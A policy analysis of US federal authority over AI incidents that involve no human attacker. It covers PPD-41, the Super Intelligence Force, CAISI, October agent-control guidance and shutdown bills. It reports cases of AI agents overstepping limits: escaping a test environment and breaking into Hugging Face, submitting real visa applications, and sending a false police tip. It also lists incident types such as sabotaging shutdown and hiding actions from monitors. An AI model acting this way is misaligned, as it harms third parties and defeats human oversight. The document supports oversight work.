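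The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most US sanctions, is a worse fit. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. An American developer's faulty test does not qualify on any natural reading. The act also exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers. The existing emergency order on information technology was designed for imports and foreign adversaries, according to the Harvard Law Review.

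IEEPA might still help against a foreign cloud company that knowingly kept a copy running. The president could declare the company's conduct to be the threat and block its property and its dealings with Americans. That would pressure the company over days or weeks, but it would not switch off the server.

Courts may be less willing to accept broad readings of these laws than they once were. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the administration had imposed under emergency powers. The doctrine at issue in that case requires clear permission from Congress for decisions of great importance. War on the Rocks reported that a customer of Anthropic cited the same doctrine when it sued over the Fable order in June. But Anthropic had obeyed the order long before any court could rule on it. In an emergency, an agency with a weak legal argument might therefore still get the shutdown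 it wanted if the company chose not to fight.

### Who decides when the model runs again?

PPD-41's rule about restarting systems covers only federal agencies. Under the White House annex, the agency that owns a system decides whether to restart it. If the incident affects other agencies or services to the public, the agency receives written advice, with any caveats and conditions.

Under this rule, an agency that uses a commercial model can choose when to reconnect its own system, but it has no say over whether the developer runs the model for other customers. If officials applied the same rule to private companies, the developer would decide about its model after receiving written advice from the FBI and CISA. That would be better than the present position, because the developer would have to consider an outside opinion and could not easily claim later that nobody had warned it.

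The rule assumes, however, that the owner has good reason to be careful. An agency that restarts a compromised system too early suffers many of the consequences itself, but a developer that restarts a model too early may harm somebody else, as OpenAI did when it resumed its cyber tests in July. Written advice would not have helped in that case unless OpenAI had told the agencies about the earlier trouble on its own network.

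The Fable order offers a different model, in which the government must agree before the restart. Anthropic restored global access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so another developer could not use them to learn what it would have to prove.

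A sound decision would also need evidence from someone other than the developer that the behaviour had stopped. In October, the Super Intelligence Force was still considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. CAISI already evaluates frontier models under agreements with developers, so it could test a corrected model before it went back online. If the model failed, CAISI would have no authority to keep it offline.

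## Who would lead the federal response today?

No single body would lead the federal response to an AI crisis without a threat actor. Under PPD-41, the FBI, CISA and ODNI would each lead one line of effort if the crisis was also a significant cyber incident, but nobody would lead the work on the model itself. The most prominent body that could claim that role is the White House's Super Intelligence Force, but press accounts of its charter describe a group that studies problems and makes recommendations. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, is better placed to understand a misbehaving model, but it can't give a developer orders.

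### What is the Super Intelligence Force?

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after AI executives signed a safety accord at the White House. Its chair is Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August. Trump named three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Hindustan Times lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among its members.

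Most public information about the charter comes from the press. Cybernews, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Force will assess AI's risks, review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Hindustan Times adds that the Force will examine whether AI developers should be legally required to notify the government of such incidents. The Force's report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation.

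The review of reporting is badly needed, since a developer whose agents break into another company has no general federal duty to tell anyone. The review of response powers may achieve less, because although agencies can use their existing authorities better, none of those authorities clearly lets them stop a misbehaving model. But the Force can look beyond current law. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* reports that it will also consider possible steps for Congress.

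### Would the Force run a response?

Nothing in the reported charter puts the Force in command during an incident. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes one of Clayton's responsibilities as developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (SI, short for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI). Planning a response is different from directing one. "SI-enabled threats" also most naturally means people using AI to do harm, although it could be read broadly to include a model acting by itself.

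The Force has already reacted to one model-caused case. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted real US visa applications when it was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. The practice copy had failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August and that the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

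The Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force made this demand publicly after the event and stated no penalty or legal basis. Companies still have reason to take it seriously, given the threat of renewed export controls.

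Immediate disclosure also depends on the developer noticing the incident. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not detect it for 72 days. The police department heard about it in early October and criticised the delay. A rule requiring the developer to report an incident as soon as it knows would have shortened the delay by only a few days.

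In an emergency, the president might well turn to the Force anyway. It includes several people he would want to consult, and they could presumably hold a call within hours. But its members disagree about AI. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as encouraging some oversight, while Michael and the former AI adviser David Sacks are wary of anything that could slow development. Withdrawing a popular model would divide them the same way, and the group has no known procedure for deciding quickly.

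Clayton heads ODNI, which leads intelligence support under PPD-41, the response line that involves the least work when there is no adversary. He also chairs the Force, which makes him the administration's most senior official on AI. Holding both jobs could help him bring in the intelligence agencies quickly, but it doesn't extend ODNI's role under PPD-41 to the developer's model. It might also make a foreign government more suspicious of the claim that an intrusion was an accident, because America's intelligence chief would be the one explaining it.

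### What has the Force done since October?

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It agreed to commission a report from the president's council of science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last is the closest to the question of who handles a misbehaving model. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

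Michael was assigned to design a process for developers to alert the government to breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and other problems. As of 4 December, there is no public record of this process operating. The Justice Department's task force, announced in November, gives the Force a contact for enforcement, but the task force focuses mainly on people who misuse AI.

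The Force's own report is due 120 days after it adopted the charter, which would be 12 February 2027. Kupor told Axios that the Force might end up dividing AI regulation among several agencies, though he said it was too early to know. Some Democrats doubt the Force will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan has criticized it for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress, Hindustan Times reports. Her concern is fair for emergency planning too, because a president can dissolve a White House task force as easily as he created it.

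Clayton was also to join Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, in running a working group on the September accord. The White House has since replaced Cairncross, and it isn't publicly known whether his successor has taken over that work.

### Which policies cover misbehaviour by AI?

Before October, federal policy on AI incidents dealt more with attacks and misuse than with models acting against their developers' wishes. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was broad enough to cover both. Raunak and Cihon quote its aim of limiting the damage to critical services "if systems fail", which does not require an attacker. The plan called for the government to add AI to existing incident response doctrine, and put NIST, including CAISI, in charge of working with industry on standards and on the capabilities of response teams. It therefore assumed that current arrangements could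 handle AI incidents.

Raunak and Cihon's slides from a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 set out two workstreams to carry this out, matching the categories they had proposed. One would update cybersecurity guidance for attacks *on* AI, and the other would recommend responses to misuse and malfunction. Combining misuse with malfunction makes sense for limiting harm, but it obscures who should respond. The FBI can investigate a criminal who uses a model to design a weapon, but it may have nobody to charge when a model cheats on a test.

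The work on attacks appears to be further along. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans for a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and only a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST published the road map, which has no deadlines, in a November report on the workshop. Participants had identified problems there that would affect any responder. Isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to several connected services. Investigators may also struggle to reproduce an incident, because a model can behave differently under similar conditions (ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*).

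Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, is mainly about the cyber capabilities of new models and the people who might abuse them. Agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and the final version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials agencies consult (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The order imposes no licensing or clearance requirement (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

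Early access could help responders by giving them some experience of a model before it caused trouble. But the framework applies to models that a developer plans to release, so it probably would not have covered the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

The White House accord of 29 September covers misbehaviour more directly, but only through companies' own arrangements. Signatories agreed to monitor safety internally and accept independent outside reviews. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Curi reports that Kupor and other officials think outside audits and direct reporting to company boards create legal risks under securities law that rival government oversight. Those risks may make executives more careful, but an audit cannot help a victim while an agent is still inside its network. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026)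 reports that the Force, which is to put the accord into practice, may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

### The October guidance on control incidents

On 16 October, the day after the Force's first meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published sandbox guidance, the first federal guidance written specifically for misbehaving agents. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Its central term is "SI control incident", which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep the agent under human oversight.

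An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, while a control incident originates with the AI system. One event can be both, as the Hugging Face intrusion was. The visa applications look like a control incident but probably not a cyber incident, since the State Department said its systems were never compromised. Actions that result from an outsider's planted instructions don't count as uninstructed, so the definition of a control incident excludes most cases with a threat actor. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the developer, and the guidance has a separate category for near-misses.

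Several of the practices match tasks that PPD-41 leaves unassigned. Operators should keep model weights and logs for investigators, check whether similar agents were involved, and pause those agents. Before restarting, they should confirm that their monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work and that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. They should also write an after-action report.

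The guidance assigns all of this work to the organisation running the agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that a restart should go ahead only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, but this means the company's leadership. The agencies recommend independent auditors without naming a federal one. A developer that followed every practice would handle an incident much better than OpenAI did in July, but it would still decide for itself when to run the model again.

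The guidance also separates reporting about the intrusion from reporting about the model. Companies should first meet their legal obligations, including any reports to CISA and law enforcement. They can then voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA what the agent did and why. This order is sensible for a busy legal department, but the agencies best able to interpret the model's behaviour may hear about it last. Michael's process would add another channel. In a slide presentation at the May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguished incident response from incident reporting, meaning formal notification to a designated authority (NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026)). Most federal activity since October has concerned incident reporting.

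The guidance offers less to victims. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of Mitiga, which sells security services, counted roughly 30 disclosures of unauthorised actions by agents from four developers between July and October, and said about half had reached an outside party. None of those victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the guidance's main audience. CISA publishes advice for victims of intrusions, but that advice does not explain how to obtain a developer's logs or get its model stopped.

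| Policy | Attacks on AI, or people misusing it | Misbehaviour by AI | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, through its reference to systems that fail | None directly; it gives agencies tasks |
| NIST workstreams, May 2026 | First workstream covers attacks; second covers misuse | Second workstream, alongside misuse | Voluntary guidance, partly still to come |
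| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Main subject | Only indirectly, through early access to models | Voluntary framework |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Possibly | Yes, through internal monitoring and outside reviews | Voluntary pledge |
| Super Intelligence Force charter, October 2026 | Yes | Probably, under "other incidents" | None yet |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October 2026 | Excludes actions that an attacker instructs | Main subject | Voluntary guidance |

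### What could CAISI do?

CAISI has the strongest claim to technical knowledge. It tests frontier models and their safeguards, and it drew on that experience for the October guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Commerce Department, which houses it, also manages the voluntary reviews of new models. These have already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Curi reports. (The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

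In the first hours of a crisis, CAISI's staff might be able to tell the FBI whether a model could plausibly copy itself, or tell CISA which methods of intrusion to expect. Neither would require new legal powers if the developer cooperated.

Without cooperation, CAISI could do much less. It has no power to demand records or enter a developer's premises, and it may never have seen a model that a company was using only for research. There is no public evidence that CAISI keeps a team on call for emergencies. A review can take up to 30 days, much longer than an intrusion that unfolds within hours.

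Commerce is the only department with both specialist testers and a tested, if legally doubtful, way to pressure a developer through export controls. But separate parts of the department handle testing and export controls, and PPD-41 does not make Commerce a lead for anything.

### Could anyone else take charge?

A Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG) is the obvious place to coordinate a response. The National Security Council's committees can order one to form, and its core members already know their jobs. In 2020 the agencies announced their UCG for the SolarWinds compromise three days after it became public, and they may have been working together sooner. However, a UCG has no powers of its own, and what it knew about an AI model would depend on whom it invited.

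The National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity policy. Congress created the post in January 2021, more than four years after PPD-41, and gave the director a leading role in coordinating how the government prepares for and responds to major cyberattacks. The law defines these attacks partly by their effects, so an intrusion that nobody intended could qualify. But the law doesn't let the director run criminal investigations or take over other agencies' operational powers.

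The National Cyber Director's place in PPD-41 is also unclear. The directive made the White House cybersecurity coordinator chair of the Cyber Response Group, but the White House abolished the coordinator's post in 2018. The annex allows for an "equivalent successor", who could be the director or an official on the National Security Council's staff. Someone would need to settle this before an emergency.

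The Secretary of Homeland Security has a broader mandate under Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5 (HSPD-5), which President George W. Bush issued in February 2003. It makes the secretary the principal federal official for managing domestic incidents, including terrorist attacks, major disasters and "other emergencies". The secretary coordinates federal resources when any one of four conditions applies:

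- another federal agency asks for help;
- state and local authorities are overwhelmed and ask for federal help;
- more than one federal agency has become substantially involved;
- the president tells the secretary to take charge.

HSPD-5 requires neither an attacker nor a compromised computer. It could therefore apply if a chatbot's dangerous advice sent thousands of people to hospital, a case PPD-41 probably would not cover. Almost any serious AI crisis would easily meet the third condition. Homeland Security also has long experience of organising help within hours through its disaster agency, FEMA.

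That experience is in dealing with consequences, such as overcrowded hospitals and failed power supplies. HSPD-5 does not change other agencies' legal authorities or give the secretary power over a private company's model. For technical advice, the secretary would rely on CISA, which has lost many of its staff and knows more about networks than about frontier models. PPD-41's more specific arrangements would usually govern a cyber incident, but HSPD-5 would become more important if the incident had physical effects.

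The FTC has stronger legal tools than most of these bodies but uses them slowly. It enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and it can demand documents from companies and ask a court for an injunction. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the intrusion did not prompt it.

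The inquiry could still produce useful evidence about whether developers' safety claims were true. If a developer kept selling a dangerous model while calling it safe, the FTC might also have grounds to seek a court order. But the FTC would have to show a probable violation of consumer protection law, and an accident during an internal test may not involve consumers. The FTC is an enforcement agency with no assigned role in PPD-41, so a developer would probably treat a call from the FTC as the start of a lawsuit.

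| Body | Mandate | Power over a developer | Knowledge of models | Ability to act within hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber UCG | Coordinate the response to a significant cyber incident | None of its own; members keep theirs | Depends on who joins | Good, once someone orders it to form |
| Super Intelligence Force | Review risks, reporting and response; advise the president | None known; considerable political influence | Through members' agencies and outside advisers | Could meet quickly, but has no known emergency procedure |
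| CAISI | Test models and develop standards | None | Strongest of the six | No public emergency role |
| National Cyber Director | Advise on cyber policy; coordinate planning and response | None | Small policy office | Could convene agencies |
| Homeland Security Secretary under HSPD-5 | Coordinate federal help in domestic emergencies | None from HSPD-5 | Through CISA | Good for consequences, poor for the model |
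| FTC | Enforce consumer protection and competition law | Can demand documents; needs a court to stop a practice | Mainly what its investigations uncover | Poor, except through an emergency court request |

### Is there really a gap?

A defender of the present system could argue that the government does not need another lead. A Cyber UCG can include any agency that an incident requires, so CAISI could send testers and the developer could send engineers. PPD-41 leaves every agency's existing powers intact. If the agencies disagree, the dispute can go to the president, who can put any department in charge.

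Flexibility about who leads has advantages. A lead chosen for escaped models might be the wrong one for an incident involving biological weapons. Kupor told Curi that rules based on a "static set of knowledge" would have unintended consequences, and a fixed assignment of roles could have them too. Agencies have also shown that they can work on the problem without fixed roles. NIST, the NSA and CISA wrote their guidance together, and in June the Commerce Department got two of Anthropic's models taken offline within hours.

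PPD-41 allows the relevant people to take part in the response, but it doesn't ensure that anyone calls them. The annex has no entry for AI, so nothing in the text would prompt officials to contact CAISI. If its staff did take part, they would have no assigned task and might not have seen the model before.

A harder test is deciding whether to withdraw a model from customers after one of its copies has escaped. The FBI might have the developer's records, and CISA might have an estimate of which hospitals and banks depend on the model. CAISI might be able to test whether other copies would behave the same way, and Commerce might have a legal way to press the developer to act. All four could do their work well and the group could still have no recommendation, because none of them is responsible for combining the evidence and recommending what to do with the model.

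Coordination worked better in the response to SolarWinds because it was already clear who was responsible for the important decisions, such as disconnecting the affected software. A Cyber UCG would be much less useful for a decision that no member had the authority or knowledge to make.

PPD-41 leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged, and those powers may be inadequate. Even a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG) that included every federal agency would have no clear legal means of making a developer stop an internal test or let inspectors confirm that it had stopped.

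The president would probably fill the gap by naming someone during the crisis. That person would start without agreed procedures, standing access to the developer's records or a test for when the model could safely run again. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June, over a flaw whose seriousness was disputed, shows that a fast decision may not be well informed.

Some incidents never reach a Cyber UCG. The visa applications put nobody's computer at risk, so even 20,000 of them would not have triggered PPD-41's arrangements unless the volume had overwhelmed the website. Agencies could still have coordinated informally, but the directive would not have specified who was in charge.

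The lack of a federal lead mattered less at Hugging Face than it might in future, because OpenAI agreed that its models had to be stopped and was able to stop them. The gap would be most serious if a developer disputed the danger, or if it wanted to restart a model but could not show that the behaviour was gone.

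## How could the gap be closed?

The president could close part of the gap without Congress by giving agencies a shared plan for AI incidents or by adding to PPD-41 a line of effort for the model itself. Neither step would let an agency force a developer to stop a model or open its records. That would take a new law, and several bills would create some of the missing powers. The best known, the AI Kill Switch Act, probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion.

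### A playbook for the existing directive

The smallest change would leave PPD-41 as it is and add a written playbook for incidents in which an AI model may be the source. Officials would call CAISI as soon as anyone suspected an AI agent. Each developer would name a contact who answers at any hour, and one official would be responsible for recommending whether to withdraw a model.

This would cover most of the unassigned tasks if the developer consented. CAISI could help explain the model's behaviour, check the evidence that it had stopped and advise on a restart, and CISA could warn other developers. The developer would still search its own records and make the final decisions about its model.

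Agencies need no new legal powers for any of this. They could write the playbook in weeks, and a Cyber UCG could meet within hours of an incident. CISA's AI playbook of January 2025 is a start, but it covers how to share information, not what to do about a model. A bipartisan bill from November would also strengthen coordination between CISA and technology providers, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

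A playbook is little use if the developer refuses to take part. In the incidents so far, OpenAI and Anthropic both came forward, and an official with the job of asking, and a contact to ask, might have got OpenAI and Hugging Face to compare their findings sooner. But a developer that thinks the government is overreacting might still refuse.

### A line of effort for the model

The president could go further and amend PPD-41 to add a line of effort for the model, with its own lead agency responsible for all six unassigned tasks. Commerce, acting through CAISI, is the obvious candidate. The amendment could also widen the directive's trigger to include control incidents that don't compromise a computer, such as the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted.

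The president could make this change simply by signing a directive, and the review of PPD-41 that the administration planned in December 2025 would be a good time to do it. The new lead could then start work in the first hour of an incident. However, a directive can't create powers that Congress has not granted, so the lead could recommend a shutdown but not order one. CAISI would also need more staff. Its annual appropriation is roughly $10 million, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart, according to CNAS.

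Agencies could argue over jurisdiction while the source of an incident is unknown. Before OpenAI came forward in July, the FBI could reasonably have suspected a foreign government, and an AI lead a model. If each had claimed the incident, both could have lost time.

PPD-41 already avoids most of this because its response lines run at the same time, so a model lead wouldn't have to wait for the FBI to establish a motive. The FBI and the model lead would still disagree about how to treat the developer. The FBI might want to secure evidence before warning anyone at the company, while the model lead would want to call the company's engineers immediately. The amendment could settle this in advance, for instance by giving Justice the final say on evidence until it has ruled out human involvement, and the model lead the final say on whether to recommend a shutdown.

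### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system.

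The bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. CISA would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

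Four kinds of event count as covered incidents, as long as they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
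- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these requires a threat actor. The Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could determine that a covered incident "has occurred" and order a proportionate response. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. The company would have 48 hours to request reconsideration and 60 days to go to court, but requesting reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

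The bill therefore covers restricting a model and independently checking that it has stopped, which are two of the hardest unassigned tasks. CISA could also use its new subpoena power to investigate the cause and search for earlier incidents. The bill does not provide for warning other developers or set a test for lifting an order. Homeland Security could act within hours of learning about an incident, but the 15-day reporting deadline means it might learn too late.

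The exclusion for testing is the bill's main weakness here. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) justifies the bill by citing the Hugging Face intrusion and Commerce's "awkward" use of an export law against Anthropic's models in June. The bill probably would not have covered either event. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the intrusion began in a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties.

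The counterargument is that OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test, and that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have relied on that phrase. In June, Commerce acted over a reported way to bypass a model's safeguards, which doesn't obviously match any of the four kinds of incident.

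Developers need to be able to provoke bad behaviour in tests without risking a shutdown order. Congress could protect that work and still cover escapes by limiting the exclusion to events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

Another objection is that a mistaken order could do more harm than the incident, especially if hospitals or banks depend on the model. The bill partly answers this by requiring CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, which could allow smaller steps such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The better reply is that the government has already forced two models offline without such safeguards, on a doubtful reading of export law.

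Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. That looks unlikely. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation, and President Trump dismissed AI executives' calls for a slowdown, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

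### The FRONTIER Act

A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give a similar power to Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Each order would state the conditions for lifting it. The FRONTIER Act therefore handles internal models and restarts, which both mattered in 2026, better than the Kill Switch Act does.

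Its threshold for an order is much higher, however. It requires a catastrophic risk, defined as a material risk that a single incident will cause 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The online essay *Congress moves at tech pace* concludes that a developer would have to report any model that broke out of its test environment, but that the government could act only on large events. The essay's author is not a lawyer, but the official summary supports this reading, because it lists loss of control as reportable even if no harm results. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July escape, but Commerce probably could not have ordered it to do anything.

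The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so Commerce could no longer use export controls for that purpose. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, Homeland Security and Commerce could end up in court over which had the power to act.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another online essay, criticizes the bill for doing so little to set up the new Commerce office that would run the scheme. Trahan is rewriting the bill, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Senate negotiators have their own draft, which would let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

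Democrats will control both chambers from January, and some have promised to act on AI. Their 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so any of these bills would need Trump's consent or substantial Republican support. Congress also has disputes over jurisdiction. The Kill Switch Act went to the Homeland Security Committee, while the rival bill went to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

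### Compulsory reporting and follow-up

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, addresses a different problem, which is that the government may not hear about an incident at all. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a legal duty to report incidents and a government agency with the power to follow up.

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model could not escape its controls, an escape would be an incident even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have to notify the agency of any incident within 24 hours, and the agency would coordinate containment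 where necessary.

Afterwards, the agency could investigate the cause with access to the model, including some access to its internal workings. It could then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega's scheme covers finding the cause and warning other developers better than the shutdown bills do. It is less clear on stopping a model, because he doesn't say whether containment would include the power to order a shutdown, and he doesn't address restarts.

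Ortega modelled the scheme on rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where operators report near misses as well as harm. In 2024, a US nuclear operator reported that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. The comparison is useful for setting deadlines and powers but weaker on causes, because a nuclear investigator can examine a failed valve, whereas Ortega acknowledges that researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model produced a given output.

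The scheme requires an act of Congress. Ortega applies it only to publicly released models, so the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion would have been exempt. He accepts that developers could in principle write the same kind of case for internal models, and after the events of 2026 it is hard to see why a law would leave them out.

Developers would also have a reason to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims would mean fewer reportable incidents. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on certain broad claims. That would work only if the agency had enough expertise to spot a weak case. He leaves open which agency it would be and how it would gain that expertise.

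### An independent investigator

Aviation separates investigating a failure from deciding how to respond, but none of these designs does. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but cannot write rules, which is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration. Investigators therefore don't have to defend their own earlier regulations, and companies can talk to a body that will not punish them.

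The closest equivalent in cybersecurity was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered created in 2021. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes it as a federal advisory body loosely based on the NTSB. Biden's order tied the board to PPD-41 by requiring Homeland Security to convene it after any significant cyber incident that led to a Cyber UCG. The department could also convene it at other times.

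According to TechTarget, the board issued three major reports, on flaws in the widely used software Log4j, the criminal group Lapsus$, and a Chinese state-sponsored group's 2023 breach of Microsoft. The Log4j review is the best precedent for a model-caused incident because its subject was a defect in a product rather than one attacker's campaign.

On 20 January 2025, the Trump administration removed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The acting Homeland Security secretary cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a series of attacks on US telecoms companies (SecureWorld, *Disbanding DHS Cyber Safety Review Board*). The administration also ended the memberships of an AI Safety and Security Board, Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S.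 government's cyber bench* (2025) reported. Senators including Mark Warner later asked the department to restore the cyber board (Barnabi, *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*). The bipartisan bill of November 2026 would create a new board for both cyber and AI.

A new board could find out why a model acted as it did, look for similar incidents and pass the lessons to other developers. This is needed because METR's review of the Hugging Face case, as the Institute for Security and Technology noted, was not meant to be a full investigation of the root cause. The president could recreate an advisory board by order, but only an act of Congress could give it the power to subpoena records, which the old board lacked, or protect it from another dismissal.

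A board is meant to work after an emergency and would be far too slow to help during one. The Cyber Safety Review Board's report on the Microsoft breach appeared about a year afterwards, and a developer could release several new models in that time, though a board could publish urgent findings early. Delay matters more for the decision to restart a model, which another body would have to make before the report was ready.

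### What the two institutes recommended

Two Washington think tanks published recommendations after the Hugging Face intrusion, and neither proposed putting a single agency in charge of the response. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls for standard procedures for reporting incidents that involve internal models, and for federal and state agencies that can assess the reports. It also recommends a common format for alerts about AI agents, as well as verifiable identifiers for agents that interact with critical infrastructure. Identifiers could shorten the time it takes to learn whose agent is responsible, though an agent trying to hide might not use one.

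Their most original proposal is an "Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange" through which model developers and cloud companies would jointly detect and disrupt hostile agents. They also recommend giving defenders access to the most capable models. Hugging Face had reported that safeguards on commercial models hindered its defence.

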